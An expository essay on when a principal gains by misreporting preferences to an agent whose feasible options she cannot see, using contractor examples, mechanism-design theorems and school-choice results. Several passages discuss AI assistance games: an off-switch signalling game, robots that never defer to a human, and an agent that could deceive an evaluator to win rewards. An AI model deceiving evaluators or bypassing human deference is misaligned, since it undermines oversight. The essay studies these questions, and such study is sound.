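# Strategic preference reporting by a principal who only partly knows what the agent can produce

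## The question and a model of it

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and the party who acts for her the agent. The agent can be a contractor, a department, a firm or a computer program, and it may have preferences of its own. The principal has to tell the agent what she wants. Her reporting is strategic when she chooses what to say for its effect on what the agent produces. She may describe her preferences accurately, exaggerate or understate them, or leave some out.

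Deciding what to say is harder when the principal does not know what the agent can produce, which is common in large organisations. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, describe a company headquarters that relies on a division to find investment projects or factory sites, and a university administration that relies on a department to find job candidates. The division and the department see every option and tend to propose their own favourites, so the principal may never hear of an option she would have loved.

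A principal who only partly knows what the agent can produce sometimes does better by announcing an aim slightly different from her own. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) consider a competition authority that decides which mergers to permit and cares about total welfare, the sum of firms' and consumers' gains. A firm with two possible mergers will propose the more profitable one if the authority would permit it. If the authority announces that it will permit only mergers that leave consumers no worse off, the firm may have to propose the other merger, which may produce higher total welfare. But if the profitable merger was the only one available, the authority blocks a merger that would have raised total welfare. Whether the announcement raises total welfare therefore depends on which mergers are possible, which only the firm knows.

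The general question is when a principal in this position gains by misreporting her preferences, when misreporting hurts her, and when the agent can take advantage of her whatever she reports.

### The model

An output is anything the agent might deliver, such as a building plan, a merger proposal or a job candidate. Output x has value v(x) to the principal and u(x) to the agent. The feasible set F contains the outputs the agent can actually deliver, and the agent knows F. The principal knows only that certain outputs belong to F, and these make up the known part, K. For any other output, she has at best a probability that it belongs to F.

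This is close to the set-up of Guo and Shmaya, whose agent privately observes a finite set of available projects. Each project has a payoff for each party, and both get zero if the principal picks none. The counterpart to K in *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) is a default set of technologies within the agent's larger set. The principal in that paper can use the default set without the agent's help, but here she only knows that the agent could deliver the outputs in K and still needs the agent to deliver them.

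The principal knows how much she would value any output that someone described to her, including outputs outside K, but she does not know which of them are available. This is an idealisation, since people often discover what they want only by looking at what is on offer.

The principal sends the agent a report r, which states what each output is worth to her. The report is honest if r = v, and any other report is a misreport. The agent then uses its rule, f(r, F), to pick an output from the feasible set F. The outputs the principal can obtain by varying r form her menu, which is never larger than F and may be much smaller.

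A loyal agent picks the feasible output with the highest reported value, r(x). A self-serving agent ignores the report and picks the output with the highest u(x). A compromise agent weighs the report against its own preferences, for instance by picking the output with the highest r(x) + u(x). The loyal agent's choice depends only on how the principal ranks the outputs, but the compromise agent's choice also depends on the size of the values she reports, so an exaggeration that preserves her ranking can still change what she gets.

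The rule stays fixed while the principal decides what to report. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) likewise models automated proxies, such as software that bids in auctions for an advertiser, as fixed maps from reports to actions. The assumption fits a human contractor less well, since he may suspect a client of exaggerating and discount what she says.

### A client and a contractor

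A client wants more living space and asks a contractor for a plan. Plan b is an extension, which she knows the contractor can build. Plan a is a loft conversion, which would suit her better but earn the contractor less. It is feasible only if the roof beams can bear the load. Only the contractor has inspected the beams, and the client believes plan a is feasible with probability p.

| Output | Value to the client, v | Value to the contractor, u | Feasible? |
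|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a | 10 | 2 | with probability p |
| Plan b | 6 | 8 | yes, and the client knows it |
| No plan | 0 | 0 | always |

So K consists of plan b and no plan, and F is either K alone or K together with plan a.

Suppose the client reports honestly. A loyal contractor compares 10, 6 and 0. It picks a when a is feasible and b when it is not, so the client's expected payoff is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. A self-serving contractor compares 2, 8 and 0 and picks b in either case, so the client gets 6, which makes loyalty worth 4p to her.

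Plan b has the larger total, 14 against 12, so a contractor that picks it wastes nothing. The parties want different plans. A client who receives plan b cannot tell from that alone which kind of contractor she hired, because a loyal one also delivers b when the beams are weak.

### Gain, harm and exploitation

It is easy to run together three questions about the client's position.

Can a misreport gain? It can if some report r obtains an output that the principal truly prefers to the one honesty obtains:

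v(f(r, F)) > v(f(v, F)).

Her true values v stand on both sides. The misreport changes what the agent delivers and leaves her own judgement of it alone.

A misreport can harm the principal if the inequality is reversed for some r, since she would then have done better to tell the truth.

Can the agent exploit her whatever she reports? The agent exploits her in this sense if every report leaves her worse off, and the agent better off, than her best output in F would. The comparison is now with that output rather than between reports.

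The answer depends on the contractor. With a loyal contractor, the client cannot gain by misreporting her preferences, because an honest report already gets her the best feasible plan. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains the same result for a machine assistant that aims to maximise a person's payoff, where the person's honest message is always her best action. Misreporting can also harm the client. If she says plan b is worse than nothing, hoping to push the contractor towards plan a, and the beams turn out to be weak, a loyal contractor delivers no plan and she loses 6.

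Nothing she says to the self-serving contractor can help or harm her, because the contractor delivers b regardless. When plan a is feasible, the contractor exploits her by delivering b, since she gets 6 instead of 10 and the contractor gets 8 instead of 2.

Now take a compromise contractor that adds the client's stated value to its own profit and picks the plan with the largest sum. If the client reports honestly, plan a scores 10 + 2 = 12 and plan b scores 6 + 8 = 14, so the contractor picks b. If she reports that b is worth only 3 to her, b scores 11 and the contractor picks a whenever a is feasible. When a is not feasible, b still beats no plan by 11 to 0, and she gets the same 6 as under an honest report. The misreport therefore gains her 4 with probability p and loses her nothing otherwise. But if she reports b at −9, its score falls to −1, and she ends up with no plan when the beams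 are weak. She has to choose her report before she learns which plans are feasible, so the same report can help her in one case and hurt her in the other.

A client who cannot improve on honesty therefore cannot conclude that the contractor serves her, because the self-serving contractor also gives her no reason to lie. Nor does the fact that misreports can backfire show that honesty is best, since she can sometimes do better by misreporting to the compromise contractor.

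One can put the distinction in terms of the menu. The honest principal's shortfall, measured from the best output in F, has two parts:

- the drop from the best feasible output to the best output on her menu, which no report can recover;
- the drop from the best output on her menu to the one honesty obtains, which a well-chosen misreport recovers in full. Dube calls this quantity within-range regret.

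When plan a is feasible, the honest client is 4 short with either the self-serving or the compromise contractor. She could have gained the 4 with the compromise contractor by reporting differently, but not with the self-serving contractor, because no report would get her plan a.

### How the textbook case differs

Most of the theory of honest reporting concerns a different arrangement. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) describes individuals who each report their private information in confidence to a trustworthy mediator. The theorist chooses a plan that depends on the reports, and the mediator carries it out.

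In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer, with even odds in each case. If the mediator recommends a trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at the price halfway between the two reports, an honest seller with value $0 sells at $10 or $50 and expects a profit of $30. If that seller claims a value of $80 instead, the sale goes through half the time at $90, for an expected profit of $45. The seller gains by lying, so the designer changes the plan. When exactly one party reports the value that makes it hard to bargain with (a seller's $80 or a buyer's $20), the revised plan lets the trade happen only five times in six, at the price that party reported. The seller with value $0 now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, and so no longer gains by lying.

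In the principal-agent version of this theory, the principal usually designs the rule and the agent reports to her. Here the client instead reports to a contractor whose rule is already in place, and if misreporting benefits her under that rule, she cannot change it.

Both sides also have private information, the principal about v and the contractor about F. The contractor's information differs in kind from the private information in Myerson's sale. In standard models, Gan and Li explain, everyone knows the possible actions, and the agent has hidden information about what they are worth. In their own model, both parties know the payoffs of any disclosed option, but the agent can hide the option itself. The agent can conceal a technology but cannot invent one, so concealment shrinks the principal's opportunities without misleading her about values. Armstrong and Vickers similarly distinguish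 their model from Bengt Holmström's earlier work on delegation, where every project is always feasible and the agent privately knows the state of the world that determines the payoffs.

Economists have also studied principals who have private information. In Myerson (1983), *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, the principal's choice of mechanism may reveal what she knows. To conceal it, she must choose the same mechanism whatever she knows, even though her information may affect which one she prefers. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, analyse a game of contract proposal, acceptance or refusal, and execution. The principal in these models still shapes the terms, whereas the client only describes her wishes.

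The models closest to the client's problem are recent ones of people who instruct software. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who enter parameters, true or false, into learning programs that then play a game on their behalf. They find that users can gain by entering false parameters because the other players' programs react. Dube asks when it is optimal for people to describe themselves honestly to their own proxies. In both works, the user's preferences are private but the actions open to the software are known. The client's problem combines these private preferences with the hidden options found in the project-choice models of Guo and Shmaya and of Gan and Li, where the principal's payoffs are known.

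### Terms from mechanism design

A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns messages from the parties into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who treated markets and other institutions as systems for exchanging messages. The contractor's rule is a small example with one sender and one message.

A rule is strategy-proof if no misreport ever beats the truth, whatever the other circumstances. In a group, those circumstances are everyone else's preferences and beliefs, as badger (2014) explains in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*. For a single principal, they are the feasible set F, and the condition is that v(f(v, F)) ≥ v(f(r, F)) for every v, every r and every F. The self-serving contractor meets this condition trivially, so a rule can be strategy-proof without serving the principal. Dube makes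 the same observation about a proxy that does the same thing whatever its user reports, which gives her no reason to lie to it but makes it useless to her.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by reporting honestly when she expects the others to do the same. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others report. Here honesty only has to be her best choice on average, given her beliefs, and it may turn out badly in particular cases. Usage varies, and Hurwicz's 1972 definition required the stronger property. The revelation principle is the theorem that if a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, some mechanism in which honest reporting is optimal achieves it too.

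A party has commitment if it will keep to an announced rule even when it would later benefit from breaking it. Suppose the client announces that she will accept no plan worth less than 8 to her, and the contractor proposes plan b. Accepting would give her 6 and refusing would give her 0, so her announcement is credible only if she can bind herself to refuse. Guo and Shmaya's best mechanism for an agent that may propose only one project relies on such refusals. Rejecting a mediocre project leaves the principal worse off at the time, but without the prospect of rejection the agent would have less reason to propose a better one. Commitment also matters for whoever receives a report of preferences because, as badger notes, people may hesitate to be honest with an operator who could learn their preferences and then change the rules. Dube sets that worry aside by assuming that the platform runs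 the mechanism it has published.

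## Reporting to an agent that serves the principal

With a loyal contractor, the client could not improve on an honest report. The reason does not depend on her particular numbers.

Take any feasible set F. If the principal reports her true values v, the loyal agent delivers the output in F with the highest v. Call that output x\*. If she sends some other report r, the agent may deliver something else, but whatever it delivers also belongs to F, and nothing in F is worth more to her than x\*. So for every r and every F,

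v(f(r, F)) ≤ v(x\*) = v(f(v, F)).

The argument does not depend on the principal's beliefs about F. Honesty is best for every F, so it is still best if she thinks a loft conversion is impossible or has never wondered whether it is possible. She only needs to rank the outputs, including those she doubts she can have, and can leave feasibility to the agent.

A loyal agent responds only to that ranking, so a misreport can hurt her only by changing it. Suppose she prefers x to y, so that v(x) > v(y), but her report puts y above x. If F consists of exactly those two outputs, the agent delivers y and she loses v(x) − v(y). For no F does the misreport get her a better output than a truthful report would, so if she gives probability q to F being exactly that pair, she loses at least q(v(x) − v(y)) on average.

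### What the principal can afford to get wrong

That converse allows for every conceivable F, whereas the principal knows that F contains K. Let k be the best output in K, and suppose that neither her values nor her report contain ties. An honest report never leaves her with anything worse than k, so the order of the worse outputs cannot matter as long as they stay out of contention. A misreport is harmless in every F that contains K if and only if it meets two conditions:

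- it keeps the true order among k and the outputs she prefers to k;
- it puts every output worse than k below k.

To see that the conditions suffice, let x\* be the best output in F, which is k or something better. The first condition puts x\* above every other feasible output at least as good as k, and the second puts it above everything worse. So the agent delivers x\*, as it would after an honest report.

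Both conditions are also necessary. Suppose the report ranks y above x, although x is better and both are at least as good as k. Let F be K together with x and y. The agent will not deliver x, because y outranks it, and everything else in F is worth at most v(y), so the principal loses at least v(x) − v(y). Now suppose the report ranks some y above k, although y is worse. If F is K together with y, then k is the best feasible output, but the agent will not deliver it because y outranks it.

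Suppose the client has two more ideas, a garage conversion worth 4 to her and a basement room worth 2, and doesn't know whether either is feasible. She knows she can have the extension, worth 6. She loses nothing by reporting the garage at 1 and the basement at 3, because a loyal contractor can always build the extension instead. But if she reports the garage at 7, she loses 2 whenever the garage is feasible and the loft is not. Her earlier mistake of reporting the extension as worse than nothing breaks the second condition, because it ranks "no plan" above k.

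Knowing part of F thus lets her be careless about poor outputs, but she must correctly rank k and all outputs better than anything she knows she can have. Apart from k, these outputs all lie outside K, and they may well be the ones she has thought about least.

### The same result in assistance games

Researchers in AI safety have reached the same conclusion through a different argument. In an assistance game, a human and a robot both aim to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what it is, and the robot must learn it from what she says or does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends their earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In a signalling game, an informed sender picks a message and an uninformed receiver responds to it.

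Here the message is a set of choices between pairs of possible acts. For each pair, the human can choose either act or answer that she cannot tell them apart, so n pairs allow 3ⁿ messages. The robot uses the message to estimate her utility and proposes an act x to replace the status quo, o. It can carry out x, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either lets x go ahead or switches the robot off.

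Their Proposition 4 repeats the earlier paper's result that honesty is always best for the human. They justify it in one line, using essentially the argument for loyal agents. However, the two results differ slightly.

Unlike the loyal agent above, which receives the whole of v, the robot receives n comparisons and infers the rest. Even after an honest message, it may therefore propose a mediocre x, and some untrue message might happen to lead it to a better one. Deferral protects a clear-headed human from acts worse than the status quo, but it does not help her find better acts that the robot did not propose. The proposition holds when the message determines everything relevant to the robot's choice.

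Benavoli and colleagues allow one exception. Suppose the human values x at 7 and o at 6, but a lapse of judgement will add 2 to o at the moment of choice, so she would pick o if the robot deferred to her. They argue that if she foresees the lapse, her best message is one that leads the robot to rate o above x as well. They add that this depends on the particular lapse and would not be optimal in repeated play, though they leave the proof for later work. The exception also holds only if gains are measured by her momentary judgement, because by her true values the lie gets her 6 when she could have had 7.

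These results concern one human and one robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) points out that an impossibility theorem from voting theory applies when there are several humans. Benavoli and colleagues expect that deception may arise with several humans.

### When the agent holds different beliefs

An agent can share the principal's values and still disagree with her about the facts. Suppose a risky output yields a payoff of 10 in a good state and 0 otherwise, while a safe output yields 5 in either state. The principal puts the probability of the good state at 0.8, and the agent puts it at 0.4. She reports what each payoff is worth to her, and the agent applies its own probability.

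If the principal reports honestly, the agent values the risky output at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and delivers the safe one, which is worth 5. She values the risky output at 0.8 × 10 = 8. If she reports 13 instead of 10, the agent's estimate rises to 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 and it delivers the risky output. She gains 3 by her own beliefs but loses 1 by the agent's, because under the agent's beliefs the risky output is still worth only 4 to her.

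Whether she should exaggerate depends on why she and the agent disagree. The agent takes the risk after an honest report if its probability for the good state is above 0.5, and after the exaggerated report if that probability is above 5/13, or about 0.38. Exaggerating therefore changes the outcome only when the agent's probability is between the two thresholds. If she would adopt that probability on hearing it, perhaps because the agent has inspected the roof and she has not, exaggerating can only hurt her, because in all of these cases she would agree that the risky output is worth less than 5. Exaggerating can help if she has good grounds to think the agent is misinformed.

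A forum post, *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, describes an AI agent of this kind. The agent treats an evaluator's rewards as evidence about the evaluator's utility function, allowing for what the evaluator believes about the state of the world. It then uses its own beliefs about the state to maximise that utility. The post conjectures that such an agent would not try to deceive the evaluator, since a well-informed evaluator gives more informative rewards. In an example from the discussion, the agent could get high rewards by making the evaluator think they had probably reached a state worth 10. It does not, because it chooses actions by its own estimate of the state's worth, not by the reward.

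A commenter asked whether the evaluator has an incentive to deceive the agent. The agent chooses the plan that is best according to its own beliefs, so an evaluator with different beliefs would prefer to give whatever rewards lead it to the plan she thinks best. The person who replied agreed, and doubted that the two sides could in general find strategies that are each optimal given the other's. They added that human evaluators "would be wise to report utility honestly" and not assume they know something the AI does not. This is good advice for an evaluator who would accept the AI's beliefs after exchanging information with it, but it is less convincing for one who has evidence that the AI is wrong.

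The principal can sometimes avoid the lie by reporting the value of whole outputs, with her own view of the risks included. She can then truthfully report 8 for the risky output and 5 for the safe one, and a loyal agent delivers the risky one. The robot in Benavoli and colleagues' model learns a utility of this kind, without separating the human's tastes from her beliefs. They discuss an objection from Garber and colleagues, who assume that the human and the AI disagree about the state of the world. Benavoli and colleagues attribute the problem to models in which the AI forms its own beliefs and infers only the human's tastes, but they grant that such disagreement undermines their own guarantees too, and they leave a solution to future work. But an agent that simply accepts the principal's 8 ignores what it knows about the state. If the agent's 0.4 was right, she gets an output worth 4 when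 she could have had 5.

### When the report is too short

The honesty theorem assumes that the principal can rank every output, but many application forms do not allow this. *Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2006) reports that more than 90,000 students a year in New York City sought places in about 500 school programmes, and each could list at most 12.

Some admission systems are much like a loyal agent with an unknown F. Serial dictatorship, for example, goes through the students in order of priority and gives each the college she ranked highest among those with places left. The colleges with places left are her F, and she does not know which they are when she submits her list. If she can list every college, honesty is best. If the form limits how many she can list, leaving a college out has the same effect as reporting that it is worse than no college at all. A student with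 more acceptable colleges than lines on the form therefore has to misreport, and she can choose only which colleges to leave out.

Haeringer and Klijn give an example in which four students apply to three schools through deferred acceptance. Schools accept applicants provisionally and drop the lowest-priority ones when others with higher priority apply. When everyone submits a full list, one student gets her third choice. When everyone lists only their two favourites, she gets no place, and the other students' places stay the same. She would have done better to list her third choice in place of one of her two favourites.

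The principal should still rank the options she lists in her true order of preference. Haeringer and Klijn prove, for deferred acceptance and another common system, that a student never loses by ranking the schools she lists in her true order. With a loyal agent, the same result follows from the honesty theorem, because the agent chooses from the listed part of F, and the true order is best whatever set the agent chooses from.

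The client must choose which plans to list without knowing for sure which are feasible. Suppose she may name only two, and a loyal contractor delivers the best feasible plan on her list, or nothing if neither is feasible. Three plans are worth 10, 8 and 5 to her and are independently feasible with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Plans she lists | Her expected value |
|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 5.80 |
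| 10 and 5 | 6.15 |
| 8 and 5 | 6.25 |
| All three, if the form allowed it | 7.375 |

The client's best list leaves out her favourite plan. Chade and Smith (2006), in *Simultaneous Search*, study this kind of choice, in which someone pursues several uncertain options at once and can use only one of those that succeed. Their problem belongs to a wider class in which finding the best set is computationally very hard, but they show that a simple procedure solves theirs. It starts with the best single option, then keeps adding whichever option improves the set most. For the client, it first picks the plan worth 5, which has an expected value of 4.5 on its own, and then adds the plan worth 8.

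*College Assignment Problems Under Constrained Choice, Private Preferences, and Risk Aversion* (Hernandez-Chanto, 2020) applies the procedure to serial dictatorship. Sufficiently risk-averse students list the colleges most likely to have places, in their true order of preference. Some students can still be fully honest. A student who can list n colleges and is among the first n in the queue can list her n favourites, because at most n − 1 students are ahead of her and they cannot fill all n colleges. If fewer than n colleges might have a free place, a student can list them all, so the limit does not affect her.

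Knowing K helps in a similar way. The principal never needs to list anything worse than k, so a list is long enough if it has room for k and everything she prefers to k. A client who knows she can have the extension, and prefers only the loft to it, needs to list only those two plans, however many others the contractor could draw up.

*Constrained School Choice: An Experimental Study* (Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn, 2010) found in the laboratory that more people misreported when lists were short, and that most misreports came from including a safe school. The limit also reduced the share of people who played a dominated strategy, meaning one that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats. Confusion therefore seems unlikely to explain the extra misreporting, though a list can be a poor choice without being dominated.

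A report can also leave too much open when it takes the form of an action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as she would alone, choosing at random among the placements that suit her goal. A block at the side then has probability 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second. If the robot previously gave the first shape probability b, Bayes' rule raises this to

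b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The result is above one half only if b is above one third. With b = 0.2, the result is one third, and the robot builds the second shape. A person who wants the first shape does not get it, even though she made the only move that suits her goal. Placing the block on top would not help, since that suits only the second shape.

The person and the robot can resolve this by treating moves as signals. Someone who wants the second shape puts the block on top to make her goal clear, even though putting it at the side would have served her equally well if she were working alone. A robot that anticipates this can read a block at the side as a request for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games where actions can separate the goals, one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal solution. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had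 already shown in 2016 that watching a person perform a task optimally is generally not the best way for a robot to learn her goal, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* recounts. Acting as she would alone can therefore be a poor way for a person to report her goal, even to a robot with no aims of its own, and choosing a clearer move instead deceives nobody.

### When the principal does not know her own preferences

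The honesty theorem still holds when the client is uncertain about her values, as long as that uncertainty is unrelated to what is feasible. Suppose a loft would be worth 14 to her under a high roof and 4 under a low one, and she thinks the two equally likely. If roof height is unrelated to what is feasible, she can report the average, 9, and the proof still works with expected values in place of v. But if only low roofs have beams strong enough for a loft, every loft she can get is worth 4, and if she reports 9, she gets one instead of an extension worth 6. She should report the loft's expected value in the cases where it is feasible, which here is 4.

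Reporting is harder for her when the form requires an answer she does not have. To model a person who struggles to tell similar options apart, Benavoli and colleagues add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to her value for each option. She then picks the better option x over y with probability Φ((v(x) − v(y)) / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, she picks the wrong option 36% of the time when the values differ by 0.5, 24% when they differ by 1, and 2% when they differ by 3. If F is exactly that pair, each mistake loses her the difference in value, so her most frequent mistakes are also her smallest, and her average losses are about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.05. They also consider a version in which she may answer that she cannot tell.

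Some options are also hard to compare because she judges them by several criteria and has no settled way to trade one against another. In one example, act A scores 9.47 and 3.05 on two criteria, act B scores 9.1 and 8.88, and act C scores 7.25 and 1.79. A and B both beat C on each criterion, but A beats B only on the first. She may choose differently between A and B on different days, and a robot that assumes a single consistent utility will treat the reversals as errors.

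This can take control of the outcome away from her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's utility and models her as prone to error never does best by deferring to her. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept a single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

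The client has no true ranking of a pair like A and B, so she answers honestly by leaving the pair open. A loyal agent can still discard C whenever A or B is feasible, and if both turn out to be feasible, it can go back and ask her.

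## Which agents make honest reporting safe

The client can safely report honestly to the loyal contractor, which serves her, and to the self-serving one, which ignores her. Many agents fall between these two, looking after their own interests but still giving her no reason to misreport. Each acts as if it had drawn up a list of outputs before reading her report and then let her choose from it.

### The menu characterisation

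An agent's rule is strategy-proof for the principal if and only if, for every feasible set F, there is a set S(F) that does not depend on her report and from which the agent always delivers an output that her report ranks highest. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) prove this for systems that match applicants to institutions in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, and their short proof carries over to a single principal.

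Suppose first that the rule is strategy-proof, and let S(F) be the menu M(F). The menu contains the output f(r, F) for every possible report r, so it does not depend on which report she makes. Because the rule is strategy-proof, none of these outputs is worth more to her than f(v, F), so an honest report gets her the best output on the menu, whatever her values v are.

Suppose instead that the agent always delivers the output in some fixed set S(F) that the principal's report ranks highest. It then behaves as a loyal agent within S(F), so honesty is best for the same reason as before.

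This rules out the compromise contractor, which picks the plan with the highest r(x) + u(x). The client can get any feasible plan from it by reporting a high enough value for that plan, so her menu is the whole of F. To be strategy-proof, the contractor would always have to deliver her favourite plan in F, which would make it loyal. The same is true of any agent that she can steer to every feasible output. An agent that favours its own interests can therefore make honest reporting safe only if there are some feasible outputs it won't produce whatever she reports.

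### Where the result comes from

Economists call the version with prices the taxation principle. A tax schedule is a menu of this kind, since the government posts the tax due at each income and the taxpayer chooses an income. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea back at least to Peter Hammond's work of 1979, and the name to Roger Guesnerie's of 1981. In an auction, the principle means that the price a bidder pays for a bundle of goods can depend on the bundle and on the other bids, but not on her own bid. If two bids won the same bundle at different prices, a bidder whose honest bid led to the higher price would make the other bid instead (*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, 2016). In the case closest to the client's problem, which has a single buyer, a mechanism is truthful if and only if it amounts to a menu of allocations with prices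 attached (*Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, 2014).

Gonczarowski and colleagues credit the characterisation to Hammond's 1979 paper, but that paper covers a special case. According to Hammond's summary in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, it concerns economies with a continuum of people, where no individual affects the whole. There, the incentive-compatible mechanisms are those that let each person choose from a set that doesn't depend on her own characteristics. In a small group, each person's menu also depends on what the others report. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, attributes a theorem for finite groups to a 1985 publication by Burkov and Enaleev. They belonged to the same Soviet school as Novikov, which worked on planning largely apart from Western economists. A principal who reports alone is a simpler case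 than either, because F takes the place of the other people's reports.

### What the agent can keep for itself

The characterisation does not restrict which outputs the agent puts on the menu. The agent may first narrow F according to its own preferences and then serve the principal within what is left.

Suppose the contractor can also build a garden studio, worth 9 to the client and 7 to the contractor, and that the loft conversion (10 and 2) and the extension (6 and 8) are both feasible. One kind of contractor turns down any job worth less than 5 to it. It drops the loft, asks the client which remaining job she likes best, and builds the studio. She prefers the loft, but no report would have got it for her, so she loses nothing by being honest.

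A rival contractor starts with the plan the client ranks first, but if that plan would earn it less than 5, it builds its own most profitable plan instead. An honest client ranks the loft first and gets the extension, worth 6 to her. If she had ranked the studio first, she would have got it, worth 9 to her. Both contractors refuse to build the loft, and either would build the studio or the extension, depending on her report. She has a reason to misreport only to the rival, which decides whether to refuse a plan only after reading her choice. Dube finds the same difference among software agents, where honesty remains optimal if a program optimises within its constraint but may not if a filter alters the program's choice afterwards.

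A contractor that insisted on earning at least 8 would offer only the extension or no plan, and in this example would serve her no better than the self-serving contractor. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) treats the menu as a measure of a person's influence. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter whose vote decides the result has both outcomes on her menu, and every other voter has only one. No voter can gain by voting against her own preference.

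The agent can also choose the output it prefers when two outputs on the menu are equally good by the principal's report. Burkov's fair play principle includes this, with a planner in the agent's place. The planner gives each party a plan that is best by that party's own report and, if several plans meet this condition, picks the one it prefers.

Honest reporting can be safe even if the agent leaves out the outputs it expects the principal to love, as long as that expectation does not come from her report. But if the agent learns from her reports on earlier jobs, an honest report on one job can shrink her menu on a later one. The characterisation does not rule this out, because it covers only one report at a time.

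Deferred acceptance, the school admission procedure described earlier, has this form, and Gonczarowski and colleagues work out each student's menu. They run the procedure without the student and with the schools making the offers. Her menu is every school that ranks her above an applicant it admits in that run. The menu isn't apparent from the usual description of the procedure, and people in strategy-proof systems often submit reports that can only hurt them. In a serial dictatorship the menu is easy to see, because it consists of the places left when the student's turn comes.

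A contractor can make its menu plain by listing the plans it is willing to build and letting the client pick one. If it doesn't, a client who can ask for several quotes could test whether a particular plan is on the menu by reporting that only that plan is acceptable. If the contractor's rule is strategy-proof, it will offer her the plan exactly when it is on her menu.

### When the agent's preferences are reports too

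So far only the client has reported anything, and the contractor's preferences have been part of its rule. Suppose instead that a renovation platform asks both of them to rank the plans and then picks one by a published rule. A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently now applies. It has three conditions:

- there are finitely many outputs, and at least three;
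- each party may have any strict ranking of them;
- every output results from some combination of reports.

Under these conditions, a rule is strategy-proof for everyone only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular party always gets its first choice. So if the platform can end up with any of three or more plans, the client or the contractor can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one of them always gets their first choice.

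Sometimes the contractor can gain from misreporting even though the client cannot. Suppose the platform strikes out whichever of three plans the contractor ranks last and gives the client her favourite of the other two. The client ranks the loft first, then the extension, then a garage conversion. The contractor ranks the extension first, then the loft, then the garage. If both are honest, the platform strikes out the garage and the client gets the loft. If the contractor claims to like the loft least, the platform strikes out the loft and the client gets the extension, which is the contractor's real favourite. The client cannot gain from misreporting because only the contractor's ranking determines which two plans she chooses from.

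For two parties, the theorem follows from the menu characterisation. Suppose neither can ever gain by misreporting.

1. If both rank plan x first, the result is x. Some pair of reports leads to x. If the client changes hers to put x first, x is still on her menu, so the result is still x. The contractor can then make the same change.
2. If both prefer x to y, the result is never y. Suppose it were. Then x was not on the client's menu, or she would have got it, so the result stays y if she reports x first and y second. The contractor can make the same change, and the result again stays y. But now both rank x first, which contradicts step 1.
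3. Let the client rank x first and y second, and the contractor y first and x second. By step 2, the result is x or y. Say it is x, and hold the client's report fixed. Plan y is not on the contractor's menu, or it would have got y. Nor is any other plan z, because the contractor could then get z by ranking y first and z second, although both parties would prefer y. So the contractor cannot move the result away from x. The client can therefore obtain x whatever the contractor reports, and she gets it whenever she ranks it first. Call this controlling x. If the result had been y, the contractor would control y by the same argument.
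4. So for any two plans x and y, either the client controls x or the contractor controls y. They cannot control different plans, since each might rank its own first. Suppose the client controls x. For any other plan y, take a third plan z. The contractor does not control z, so the client controls y. She therefore gets her first choice every time.

The last step requires a third plan. With only two plans, the platform could build the loft if both parties prefer it and the extension otherwise, and neither party could gain by lying.

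None of this restricts a principal whose agent has fixed, built-in preferences. The theorem requires the rule to withstand misreports by everyone, for every ranking they might have, but here the agent has only one ranking and does not report it. If the platform knows the contractor's ranking and always strikes out the garage, nobody can gain by lying. When only the principal reports, a dictatorial rule is one that always gives her the best of the outputs she can obtain, as in the menu characterisation, even if she can obtain only two of twenty.

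A preference that is built in by the time it is reported can still have been chosen earlier. A firm that chooses the priorities to program into its quoting software is in effect choosing a report, and it may have reason to choose priorities that differ from its own.

### Averages and medians

Some agents choose a quantity instead of picking from a list of plans. Suppose the client wants 6 metres of garden wall, the contractor would rather build none, and the contractor settles on the average of the two figures. If she honestly asks for 6 metres, she gets 3. If she asks for 12, she gets (12 + 0)/2 = 6, which is what she wants. The 6-metre wall was on her menu, but she did not get it by reporting honestly, so the rule fails the test. In general, if the client's ideal is t and the contractor's is s, she gets t by reporting 2t − s. She has to know s to calculate this report. If the contractor's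 ideal were also 6, asking for 12 would get her a 9-metre wall.

A median, the middle number of three, does better. Suppose the contractor takes the median of her figure, its own figure and a fixed number, say 4. If she wants 6 metres and the contractor wants 0, an honest report gets her a 4-metre wall. Asking for 12 also gets her 4, and asking for less than 4 gets her a shorter wall, which she likes less. Her menu is every length from 0 to 4 metres, and an honest report gets her the one closest to 6.

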